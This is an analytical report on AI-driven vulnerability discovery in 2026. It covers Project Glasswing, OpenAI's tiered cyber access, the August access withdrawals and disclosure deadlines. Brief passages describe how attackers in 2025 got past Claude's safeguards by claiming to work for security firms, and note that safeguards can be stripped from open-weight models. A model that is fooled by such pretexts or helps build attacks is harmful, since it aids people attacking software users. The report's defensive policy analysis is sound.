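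For researchers who had mostly worked on members' software, the 57% fall amounts to only about one fewer flaw every two years, and some of it may continue a decline that began in 2025. Overall, members received about three times as many outside reports as before, mostly because of newcomers.

### Problems with the comparison

Chinese firms are an awkward comparison group. The 27 that Mosk identified by name averaged five disclosures a month before the launch, compared with 29 for the members, and five companies account for about two thirds of the group's flaws. Chinese law also requires companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days and forbids researchers to publish details before a fix exists. If the authorities had tightened these rules in April, the members' increase would look too large by comparison. Mosk found no sign of this. Both Chinese firms and independent researchers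 working on Chinese products published more flaws after the launch.

A bigger problem is that Chinese firms lacked every leading American model, not only Mythos Preview. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, and when Mosk added a separate effect starting that month, the estimate for Mythos Preview fell from about 120% to about 63%. This adjustment may be too large, because it attributes March's increase to Opus 4.6 even though partners were already using Mythos Preview that month.

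The non-Chinese companies are a fairer match, but the comparison with them covers only two months after the launch. Some of the 26 may also have been among the 40-odd organisations that Anthropic didn't name, which would make the 40% estimate too low.

Most of the members' increase came from June onwards, when the cause is harder to identify. Monthly disclosures by Oracle, which was not a launch partner, rose from about 28 before the launch to 719 between June and September. Oracle may have joined Glasswing in June or used another company's model. Anthropic's secrecy about who has joined therefore makes the programme harder to evaluate.

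Besides the model, members had up to $100 million in credits to share, help from Anthropic and a strong reason to search their code immediately. Epoch AI suggested that some of the surge in discoveries may reflect this spending, and that earlier models could perhaps have found many of the same flaws. Mosk's results are good evidence that this combination led companies to disclose many more serious flaws, but much weaker evidence of how many of those flaws only Mythos Preview could have found.

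### The share of flaws that attackers used

Compared with the large non-Chinese companies, the share of members' flaws that attackers exploited within three months fell by about two thirds, from 1.9%, but the number exploited stayed at about 6.5 a month. The fall in the share looks like the study's most important result, and it is the easiest to misread. A simple calculation with rounded figures shows how the share could fall while the number stayed the same.

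| | Before access | After access, with attacks unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that members disclose each month | 350 | 583 |
| Of these, exploited within three months | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Share exploited | 1.9% | 1.1% |

Disclosures rise by two thirds in this example, about as much as they did in April and May. The share falls by 40% even though attackers break in as often as before, an effect Mosk calls dilution. The measured fall was larger than 40%, but the estimate is so imprecise that dilution could account for all of it.

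The same caution applies to zero-days, which here means flaws attackers were already using when the maker disclosed them. Their share of disclosed flaws fell by 60–70%, depending on the comparison. Companies often learn of a zero-day by catching an attacker, whereas they find other flaws by reading code. If they read much more code, zero-days will make up a smaller share of the flaws they find, even if attackers are using just as many.

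If early access had helped members fix flaws before attackers exploited them, the number of zero-days should have fallen. It didn't, but this isn't strong evidence that Glasswing failed. Attackers exploit only about four zero-days a month in members' products, too few for even a large drop to show up clearly within half a year. Before April, attackers had probably also prepared most of the zero-days they used in those months. The figures rule out a doubling of attacks on members' products, but not a moderate rise or fall.

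The unchanged number is still mildly good news, because members disclosed far more flaws, and disclosing a flaw shows attackers where to look. The new flaws looked as dangerous as older ones on a standard scoring system, and the number with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds, but attackers don't seem to have exploited more flaws. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws. If so, they could start exploiting more flaws once they have models that do the work for them.

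The comparison with Chinese firms is inconclusive. Only eight flaws in their products were exploited within three months during the period, compared with 59 at member companies, and evidence of attacks on Chinese products typically takes about six months to appear.

### Defenders without access

Operational technology is the equipment and software that controls physical machinery, such as pumps and power stations. Its suppliers were poorly represented in the first group. Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* reported their complaints, citing four anonymous sources. One source said the people deciding on access "weren't thinking in those terms". Hackers backed by Iran had recently disrupted control systems made by Rockwell Automation in several American sectors.

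Anthropic brought power and water companies into Project Glasswing after eight weeks. The delay matters more for them than for a cloud company, because they can rarely switch their systems off to fix them and often depend on suppliers for updates. Nobody has linked a particular attack to the delay. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, warned that organisations also need to know where to start once they have access. Most water companies would probably benefit more from their suppliers having the model than from having it themselves.

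Independent researchers got no access at the launch and had to rely on weaker public models. Anthropic could vet a few dozen companies much more easily than thousands of individuals, some of whom use only a pseudonym. But restricting access also meant that few people without a stake in Glasswing could check Anthropic's claims about the model. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Lets Claude Mythos Spread Its Glasswings* compared the restriction to security through obscurity and suggested it might be a marketing gimmick. AISI's tests confirmed a real advance, which partly addresses that complaint, but AISI also needed privileged access to run them.

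All the launch partners have their headquarters in the United States. Other countries still benefited when Microsoft or Apple fixed a flaw, since users everywhere get the same updates. But those countries gained little protection for software made domestically, such as a national health-record system, unless its maker was among the unnamed members or joined in June.

China and Russia still have no access. Anthropic has a good security reason for excluding China, because a Chinese company would have to tell its government about any flaw it found using the model, probably before it had a fix. But people far outside China own Chinese routers and cameras, which attackers often take over in large numbers and use in other attacks. Some of the harm from the exclusion therefore falls on countries that Anthropic did not want to exclude.

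### Could cheaper models have done the same?

Some critics thought that the restriction was pointless because ordinary models could already find the same flaws. Their main evidence is *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, in which Fort tested eight smaller models on the flaws Anthropic had chosen to publicise. All eight recognised the most prominent one, a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest model cost $0.11 per million tokens (a token is a fragment of text, roughly a short word). Fort founded AISLE, which has its own AI system for finding flaws, so he had a commercial interest in the result.

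The models Fort tested had a much easier task than Mythos Preview. He gave each of them the single function that contained the flaw, explained what the function did and asked whether it was secure. In some tests he also hinted at where to look. Mythos Preview had to find that function in an entire operating system. Fort stated these limits, but people who cited the test often left them out.

Two days after the announcement, Fort added a test that a critic had suggested. He showed the models the corrected FreeBSD code, and they wrongly reported a flaw in 13 of 19 attempts. Only one model was right every time. The models had scored eight out of eight in the original test, but a program that always answered "vulnerable" would have done the same, so that score is weak evidence that they could tell vulnerable code from secure code. They also did much worse on the harder OpenBSD flaw, where one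 small model worked out the whole attack and another declared the code secure.

The security company Semgrep ran a more realistic test, giving models whole files and software tools. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 matched the best closed models on one flaw in six of eight attempts, while a DeepSeek model never found it. But *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that the models still knew which file to search. AISLE's own system provides stronger evidence, because it found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished searching it.

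Cheaper models were much further behind on exploits. The full FreeBSD attack needed more than 1,000 bytes, but the flaw gave an attacker room for only about 304. Mythos Preview got around this by splitting the attack across 15 requests. When Fort described the problem to the smaller models, none proposed this, although several suggested other methods that he didn't test.

The critics were therefore partly right. Keeping Mythos Preview private probably did little to stop a skilled attacker from finding flaws, but it withheld an unusual ability to turn them into working attacks. Fort's evidence also weakens the complaint about exclusion. If cheap models can do much of the searching, a company outside Glasswing could have started searching in April with the tools it already had, provided it had people who could sort real flaws from false alarms.

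### How long the head start lasted

Restricting access to the model could only delay the spread of its capabilities. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) expected such capabilities to be public within a year.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 on 23 April, only 16 days after Glasswing. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it scored 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks, slightly above Mythos Preview's 68.6%. But AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, as Epoch AI explains, and Glasswing members had a stronger one. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit development, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, according to Mosk.

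Open-weight models are a better guide than a rival developer's models to when attackers will catch up, because anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. OpenAI, by contrast, restricts dangerous uses of its public models, though it later gave many more defenders access than Anthropic did.

In July, AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this gap as preparation time for defenders.

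| Basis for the estimate | When others reach Mythos Preview's level | Time after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's score on AISI's expert tasks | 23 April 2026, for the early version only | 16 days |
| Usual lag of open-weight models | August to November 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's trend for leading models | About November 2026 | About 7 months (3 to 13) |
| Anthropic's forecast for many other companies | December 2026 to June 2027 | 8 to 14 months |

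The open-weight estimate probably slightly overstates how quickly these models catch up. AISI measured the lag against models from before April, and it warned that the result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview's jump. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI tested, scored only 21.4 on ExploitBench.

Another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, overtook it later in July. British and American government testers jointly examined Kimi K3 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It was still far behind the leading American models, but its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber exploits*. More recently, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on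 Epoch AI's scale, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. If that lag also holds for Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent was due in October or November.

Closed models had advanced by then. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, two OpenAI models took over a much better protected simulated network in every completed run. AISI had switched off their safeguards for the test, so the result doesn't show that any customer could do the same. In October, a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, including PHP and GitLab, had already led Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, to reconsider how dangerous open-weight models might be.

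A reasonable estimate of the head start is six months, or perhaps seven for the launch partners, who had the model in March, and four for those who joined in June. That was long enough for Microsoft and Google to find and fix many flaws. A water company that joined in June and needs a year to update its control systems will not finish until June 2027, when the longest of Anthropic's forecasts ends.

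## Verified access for security researchers, and its withdrawal

On 5 February 2026, two months before Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that any security researcher could apply to join. OpenAI launched it because its safeguards couldn't reliably tell honest requests from malicious ones, which hindered honest work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) illustrates the problem with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer might send this before fixing the code, and a criminal might send it before attacking someone who runs the same code. Under the programme, OpenAI checks who users are and relaxes some safeguards for those it approves.

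By 14 April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (OpenAI, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). Fouad Matin, a researcher at the company, told reporters that no one should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026).

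OpenAI also selected some organisations itself, though. Two days later, its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) listed 17 organisations that had signed up. Most were banks or security companies, and five were also Glasswing launch partners. The list also included Oracle, so an OpenAI model may have contributed to the jump in Oracle's flaw disclosures that began in June.

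### What each tier allows

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the levels differ. A user asks for a working attack on a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. A defender would need such an attack to check that a patch stops it. With its default safeguards, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers substitutes, such as a tool that checks which version is installed. With Trusted Access, it writes the attack and a vulnerable program to try it on. It still refuses to attack a live server, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, builds a tool for doing so. OpenAI relies largely on monitoring and the user's legal declarations to ensure that the server's owner has agreed to the attack.

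In August OpenAI reorganised approved access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The percentages in the table come from an internal test in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) and show how often a model responds to advanced requests, such as requests to bypass a login or combine several flaws into one attack.

| Access | Work it is meant for | Advanced requests completed |
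|---|---|---|
| Default (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Code review, patching, planning defences | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Finding flaws, analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins, testing patches | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red (GPT-5.6-Cyber) | Developing exploits, authorised break-in tests | 95.0% |

Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model itself is trained to refuse such requests, so Blue barely helps with them. The test leaves out the everyday defensive work that Blue is for, and OpenAI gave no comparable figure for that work. Even approved specialists had struggled before August, since GPT-5.5-Cyber completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models. Hugging Face had met the same problem in July.

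Blue has since become less useful. By late November, approved users needed Red to get fewer refusals from the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Blue users have to choose between an older model that refuses less and a newer one with the standard safeguards.

### Admission by identity and by invitation

| | Trusted Access for Cyber | Project Glasswing |
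|---|---|---|
| Number reached | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, under the April expansion | About 50 organisations at launch and about 150 more from June |
| What a candidate has to show | Identity, a lawful purpose and a well-protected account | That many people depend on it, and that it can keep the model safe |
| What happens after a refusal | No retry or appeal in August; a second attempt in some cases by November | An organisation that Anthropic never considered has no decision to contest |

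OpenAI puts the burden of proof on the applicant, but the proof it requires is fairly easy to provide. A freelance researcher can produce an identity document much more easily than evidence that millions of people depend on her work. Organisations go through a longer process, with an intake form, a check that the business is genuine and a review of whether it is suitable.

OpenAI considers more than an applicant's identity. In its June rules, it warned that approval was not automatic and would depend partly on "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That is a judgement about importance, much like Anthropic's, and it fits poorly with OpenAI's April promise to use "clear, objective criteria".

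The same rules barred approved users from using their access on behalf of customers. This makes resale harder, but it also stops contractors from using their access to protect the many small hospitals that buy security from them. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that OpenAI created a separate partner programme that month so that vetted security companies could use its models to protect customers. A hospital without its own security team may therefore benefit only if its contractor becomes a partner.

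### The August withdrawals

On 19 August, users began reporting on OpenAI's forum that their approval had disappeared. In the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user said they had passed verification on 11 August, and another said they had had access for only one day. Several said they had received no warning. The verification page showed them the option to start again, as if they had never applied. In the thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), another user reported that they could no longer open old conversations in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

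OpenAI replied that a technical issue had ended access for "a limited set of users", who would need to verify again and should look for an email with instructions. Several people followed the instructions but failed verification. One was locked out after three attempts. Another had lost approval after having it for more than a month. Support staff blamed the technical issue and advised this user to reapply, but when the new application failed, they said they couldn't change the result.

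The posts are anonymous, and people who verified again without trouble had little reason to write. But OpenAI confirmed the most important facts. On its help page, it wrote that it had "corrected a technical issue in our verification process and removed access" from the affected individual accounts. It called this "our error", apologised, and warned that reapplying might not restore access. It also said that verification allowed no retries or appeals and that support staff couldn't explain a particular result. It did, however, offer an appeal form to people whose entire account it had deactivated.

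OpenAI didn't say what the technical issue was. The wording on its help page suggests that the process had approved people without checking them properly, and that OpenAI then removed them on purpose. This would explain why some failed the second time. But one user reported passing the identity check and still getting a failure, so the new process may also have been faulty.

On 18 August, the day before the reports, OpenAI announced tighter security after pausing some of its training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Those measures concerned models in training and testing. Although the timing invites suspicion, nothing published connects them with customers' accounts.

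A July policy change is a more likely influence. *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that OpenAI had begun tightening restrictions on high-risk organisations and countries. OpenAI reviewed the new applications under its "current eligibility requirements", so some people approved in the spring may have failed a newer rule. This explanation is less convincing for the user approved on 11 August, only eight days earlier.

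On 27 August, eight days after the withdrawals, OpenAI and more than 100 other organisations called in an open letter for a global surge in cyber defence. "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses," they wrote in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They wanted AI developers to give their best models to organisations such as hospitals and infrastructure providers, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* that OpenAI offered defenders $1 billion in credits for its models the following week. That was a hundred times its February commitment, but the credits don't help defenders who can't get through verification.

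OpenAI may not have contradicted itself, because the letter was mainly about organisations and the withdrawals affected individuals. Still, this was the second time independent researchers had been left without access, after Mythos Preview in April.

Stricter account rules also caused some problems. OpenAI required individual users to sign in with a hardware security key, a small physical device. In the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user approved in April reported that their work address didn't qualify for the required security settings. Support staff suggested opening a personal account, but it failed verification.

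OpenAI later moved the deadline for hardware keys from 1 September to 1 October, and its November rules allow some people another attempt. But OpenAI still doesn't let support staff override a refusal or give details of the checks behind it, and it doesn't offer the programme in every region.

### Access that ends by government order

Defenders can also lose access to a model even when its developer wants them to have it. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had unveiled days earlier. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell foreign users from American ones.

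Two weeks later the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). Other users had to wait until the order ended on 1 July, 19 days after it began.

Officials worried about Mythos's ability to find flaws. The presidential adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, replied that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable 5 and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT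 product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). His evidence concerned Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as safer than Mythos 5, so it is of little use in judging Mythos 5.

Security executives also sent the government an *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*. They accepted that models like Mythos were good at finding flaws, but wanted the order lifted and future risk assessments conducted openly.

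The order came soon after President Trump set up an officially voluntary framework that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, but said this shouldn't become "the long-term default". Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

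In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A hospital therefore can't find out how officials choose the early users or whether it could ask to become one. The government has good reason to keep some test results secret, because they could show attackers what a model can do. But attackers would gain almost nothing from knowing the deadlines or how a hospital can apply.

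### What defenders could still do

The June order probably did limited damage, because few defenders can have come to depend on models that were only days old. OpenAI's programme kept running, and on 22 June the company released a stronger version of GPT-5.5-Cyber. A security team that both developers had approved could have moved much of its work to OpenAI, but one that had applied only to Anthropic would have had to apply to OpenAI during the interruption.

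Researchers who lost Daybreak Blue in August could still use the default model to review code and write patches. It was more likely to refuse requests to analyse malicious software or to produce a working attack for testing a patch. These refusals would have most affected someone halfway through investigating a break-in, especially if they had no access to earlier conversations.

Open-weight models were available in both months, and no developer can switch off a copy that a defender has downloaded. But a freelance researcher may not have the hardware to run a large model.

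### How widely to give access

OpenAI argued for wide access with monitoring when it expanded the programme in April. It said that no company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that risk depends on the user and the use as well as the model. AISI's figures on open-weight models suggest that keeping honest defenders out wouldn't hold attackers back for long.

Monitoring let Anthropic discover the 2025 espionage campaign, but only after the first break-ins. It also requires the developer to see what users are doing. OpenAI warned that it might limit access for customers who don't want it to keep their prompts, which could include hospitals handling patient data.

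Supporters of restriction worry about stolen accounts, false identities and resale. Their best evidence is a case in which people linked to ShinyHunters stole a customer's key to an AI service. A stricter identity check wouldn't have helped, because the customer was honest. The evidence on false identities is weaker. The 2025 attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms, but this shows only that a claim typed into a chat doesn't prove who someone is. A formal identity check would at least have made them forge something. On resale, Mitchell reports that criminals use markets for resold accounts, but gives no case of someone reselling Trusted Access.

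Hardware keys solve only part of this. They stop a thief who has tricked a user into revealing a password, because the thief also needs the device, but they don't stop a user who sells the account and device together. They also don't protect the connections that programs make to a model, which use a digital key that a thief can copy from a server. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI normally accepts these connections only from pre-approved network addresses, which would make a stolen digital key much harder to use.

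OpenAI's announcements don't give the number of approved users it has caught misusing the programme. That number would be better evidence than any of these arguments of whether the checks are too strict. On present evidence, wide access with monitoring seems right for the work Blue covers, since much of it helps defenders more than attackers. Tools that attack live servers justify the stricter checks Red requires.

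### What a dependable programme would owe its users

Defenders need to be able to plan around whatever checks a developer chooses, but the August withdrawals came without notice. OpenAI didn't accuse the affected users of misuse, so it could have let them keep their access for two weeks while they verified again. If it feared that some had used false identities, it could have started by suspending accounts that showed other warning signs. A developer should still act immediately when it sees signs of theft or an attack.

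Users who are denied access or lose it also need a reason, which can be general. Telling someone that their region is ineligible or their identity document has expired does little to help an attacker. A developer can still reasonably keep secret how it detects misuse.

An appeal is worthwhile only if the person who hears it can change the result. OpenAI can't give everyone unlimited appeals, because it has thousands of users and some are impostors. It could limit appeals to people it previously approved and promise an answer within a few days, starting with anyone dealing with a live attack.

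Finally, a developer should offer a fallback, such as letting users export their conversations and publishing which tasks the default model will still perform. The Commerce Department let selected defenders back onto Mythos 5 after 14 days, and it could write that exemption into the next order from the start. The developer would then need to know, before the order arrived, which of its users were defenders and which were foreign nationals.

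## Disclosing software flaws that AI finds

A defender who uses an AI model to find a flaw in someone else's software usually follows coordinated disclosure, which means telling the vendor privately before the flaw is made public. OpenAI did this in July, when it privately warned JFrog about the first Artifactory flaw three weeks before the public advisory. A year earlier, OpenAI had predicted in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that the practice would become necessary as AI systems grew more capable.

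Users of the software don't know about the flaw in the meantime. The secrecy protects them only if the maker uses the time to prepare a fix and attackers don't find the flaw first. AI has made both conditions harder to meet, because models find flaws faster than people can fix them and attackers can use models to find flaws too.

### Who knows what at each step

Anthropic uses its models to list suspected flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce each flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the project's maintainers, the people who look after the code, often as volunteers. The maintainers design and release a fix, and Anthropic publishes the details later.

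| Step | Who knows about the flaw | Who doesn't, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Anthropic | The maintainers, because the model may be wrong |
| Confirm | Anthropic and a security firm | The maintainers, until somebody has written a report |
| Notify | The maintainers as well | Users, because a warning to all of them would reach attackers |
| Fix | Anyone who studies the new code | Users who don't follow the project closely |
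| Publish | Everyone who looks | Organisations that don't realise a product they bought contains the flawed code |

Anthropic records its findings in a public ledger. Each entry starts as a hash, a string of characters computed from the description of the flaw. The hash doesn't reveal the description, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can use the hash to check that it hasn't been altered. After the maintainers get their report, the ledger also shows how serious the flaw is. It names the project only after the disclosure deadline, according to Anthropic (2026).

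This makes Anthropic easier to hold to account, but nobody can patch a flaw using only its hash. One published entry concerns a high-severity flaw in DHIS2, open-source software that many health ministries use to collect data. Before publication, a ministry reading the ledger could not have known that any of the several thousand entries concerned its own system.

Members of Project Glasswing also faced limits on sharing what they found. Anthropic loosened those limits in May under pressure from lawmakers, according to Quartz (2026). Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer had written to the company that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks.

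### Shorter deadlines

A deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry, since the details will come out whether or not a fix is ready. For years the usual limit was 90 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allowed another 30 days for users to install the fix. In November 2026, three days apart, Project Zero and Anthropic announced shorter limits.

| Finder and kind of flaw | Old rule | New rule |
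|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, nearly all flaws | 90 days to fix, plus 30 for installation | 90 days in total, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic, high or critical severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| Anthropic, less serious flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Anthropic, flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |
| Anthropic, wait between a fix and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

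Anthropic's new limits apply only to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. A serious flaw it reports on 31 December 2026 is due for publication on 31 March, while one it reports the next day is due on 31 January.

Both teams give rediscovery as a reason. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so finders can no longer expect it to stay secret for months. The company reports that the rate of rediscovery is rising but doesn't give the figure, which would help outsiders judge whether 30 days is too long or too short.

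Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether disclosure deadlines should depend on severity. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) defends a single deadline for all of Project Zero's reports because a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. That is a good point, but severity does affect how much damage attackers can do, and a maintainer without time to fix every flaw at once should start with the worst. Anthropic's two deadlines encourage this. Project Zero has less need for two deadlines because it reports only fairly serious flaws.

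Anthropic's deadlines are also flexible. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets a maintainer who is making progress ask for 14 more days. The company will negotiate a longer schedule for critical infrastructure and for flaws in a shared technical standard, which can include cryptographic weaknesses with no quick patch. The deadlines don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed.

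### The backlog in May

Anthropic published its first detailed figures on 22 May. Its model had found 23,019 suspected flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Most of the later figures concern only these serious flaws, so the table starts with them.

| Stage reached by 22 May | Serious flaws | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 6,202 | |
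| Assessed by people | 1,752 | 72% were still waiting |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 9% of those assessed were false alarms |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 | 31% of the real flaws were less serious than the model thought |
| Reported to maintainers | About 530, including 175 that nobody had reviewed | About 70% of the reviewed flaws were still waiting |
| Patched | 75 | 86% of those reported had no known fix |

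The 530 reported flaws include some sent without review, so they can't be treated as a third of the 1,587 confirmed ones. Some maintainers had asked for findings without waiting for a review, and Anthropic sent them 1,129, of which the model rated 175 as serious. Subtracting those 175 leaves about 355 reviewed flaws that Anthropic had reported. Another 827 were ready but unreported, so roughly 70% of the reviewed flaws had yet to be reported. The two groups total 1,182, slightly more than the 1,094 in the table, apparently because Anthropic mixed severity ratings from different assessors.

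These definitions are easy to mix up. Aspen Digital, part of the American think tank the Aspen Institute, described all 1,587 confirmed flaws as critical or high severity, although the reviewers had downgraded 493 of them. Dividing the 75 patches by the 23,019 suspected flaws gives a fix rate of 0.3%, but this is meaningless because the 23,019 flaws include minor ones and the 75 patches don't.

The model's mistakes account for very little of the loss. Nine in ten of the flaws that people checked were real, and nearly all the rest of the loss was flaws that nobody had yet checked, reported or fixed. Anthropic expected the 6,202 candidates to yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws, assuming that the unchecked candidates were as likely to be real and serious as the checked ones. If the reviewers began with the most convincing cases, the true number will be lower.

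Anthropic offered three explanations for the small number of patches. Most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and the people who write fixes were overloaded.

### Why maintainers asked for fewer reports

Several maintainers told Anthropic that they had too little time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. This is understandable, even though the flaws were already in their code, because a maintainer who gets a report has to reproduce the problem, design a fix, check that it doesn't break anything else and release a new version. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers were also receiving many poor AI-written reports from other people, which they had to read before dismissing.

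By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, an average of about 7.5 per project. A lone maintainer who spent two weeks on each flaw in turn would need about 15 weeks, which is longer than the 90-day deadline. This is only a rough guide, because some projects have several maintainers, many flaws are simple, and big projects can receive far more than eight reports.

Slower reporting doesn't by itself make users safer. Attackers can still find an unreported flaw, and the maintainer can't choose to fix it first. It would be better to report the worst flaws immediately and hold back the minor ones. Anthropic prioritises serious flaws, agrees a pace with maintainers before sending many reports, and includes a suggested patch where it can. Companies that fix their own code have patched flaws much faster. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic tool used a weaker model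 to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

The November figures cover every severity, so they can't be set directly beside the table for May.

| Stage reached by 2 November | Flaws of all severities |
|---|---|
| Suspected by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported after a firm's review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without the same check | 3,225 |
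| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Outside firms had confirmed 94% of the flaws they reviewed, but only 12% of the reported flaws had a known patch. In May the share with a known patch was 14%, but that figure covered only serious flaws, so the difference doesn't prove a decline. There is still no sign of the improvement Anthropic expected.

The best comparison uses the May total for all severities, which AI News Verified, a site that summarises AI news, gives as 1,596 reported flaws in 281 projects. By 2 November all of those reports were at least 164 days old. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws from that early group, 967 of the 1,596, or about 61%, would still have had no known fix. The real share may be somewhat lower. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company found in the autumn that many reported flaws were duplicates and stopped counting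 them. Maintainers may also have fixed some flaws without announcing it. Still, the early reports are now too old for recency to explain why so many have no known fix.

Missed deadlines kept users uninformed for longer than the policy promised. About three weeks after Anthropic launched the ledger, VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counted ten unpublished flaws that had passed the 90-day limit and 168 more due to reach it within a month. In November Anthropic acknowledged that it was still withholding reports on some serious overdue flaws. It gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days and plans to start publishing the reports in January.

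I doubt that Anthropic was wrong to wait. Publishing an unpatched flaw in a volunteer's project mostly helps attackers, unless users can switch off the affected part. But a deadline that the finder doesn't enforce gives the maker little reason to hurry. From January, the same overloaded volunteers will have a third as long to fix a serious flaw. The exemption for unreviewed findings may spare them some of this pressure. Direct reports made up 63% of the total in November, and if Anthropic treats most of these as unreviewed, its new deadlines will cover only a minority of what it sends.

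### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October, researchers reported two critical flaws in it after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web. An attacker who exploited them could run commands on a web server without a password. The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, affected versions back to PHP 5.4, released in 2012.

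The PHP team planned to release fixes on 21 October at 14:00 UTC and keep the details secret until then, but word got out early. In *PHP2Shell*, Tsai (2026) collected reports from Amazon and others as events unfolded, and the security company OffSeq published records from its honeypots (decoy servers meant to attract attacks).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone tries to use the flaws against one of Amazon's decoys |
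| 20 October, 21:57 | A request that looks like an attack reaches OffSeq's decoys |
| 21 October, 02:00–08:00 | Amazon sees more attempts, probably by several groups |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fixes |
| 21 October, 16:21 | OffSeq's decoys receive a second type of attack |
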